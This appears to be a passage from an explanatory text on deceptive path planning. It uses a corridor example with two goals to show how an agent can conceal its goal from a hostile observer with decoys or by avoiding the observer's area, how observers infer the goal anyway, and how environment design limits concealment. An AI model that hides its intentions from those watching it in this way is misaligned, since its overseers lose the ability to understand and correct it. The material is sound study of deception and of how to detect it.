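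### What an observer can still infer

Often the observer doesn't know whether the agent wants to help or mislead it. The agent may also help one observer while misleading another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans routes for an agent with a friendly observer and a hostile one, each of whom can see a different area. The agent can make its goal clear while the friendly observer is watching, then either head for a decoy while the hostile one is watching or avoid the hostile observer's area.

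An observer can include the agent's attitude in its hypotheses. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the agent walking towards its goal as usual, and 0.2 to it walking as if it wanted the other goal. At β = 1, one step left raises the probability of A to 0.728 instead of 0.881. In a very long corridor, further steps left would bring this probability close to 0.8 but never above. If the two attitudes were equally likely, the steps would provide no evidence about the goal.

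The limit of 0.8 holds only while a deceiver can keep pretending. *Deceptive Path Planning* points out that physical constraints limit deception, since the agent still has to reach its goal. Suppose the observer knows that the agent will reach A or B within five turns. After one step left, the agent has four turns remaining and B is four steps away, so either goal is still possible. After a second step left, three turns remain and B is five steps away, so the goal must be A.

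Here the observer again infers the goal by elimination, but from what the agent can still do rather than what it would prefer to do. In the corridor, each spare turn lets the agent hide its goal for one more turn. With a limit of five turns, the agent has two to spare, so its third step reveals the goal if an earlier step hasn't.

Someone who controls the environment can change it to make goals harder for agents to conceal. Miura and Zilberstein mention research on goal recognition design, which looks for such changes. In the corridor, shortening the limit to three turns would make the first step reveal the goal.
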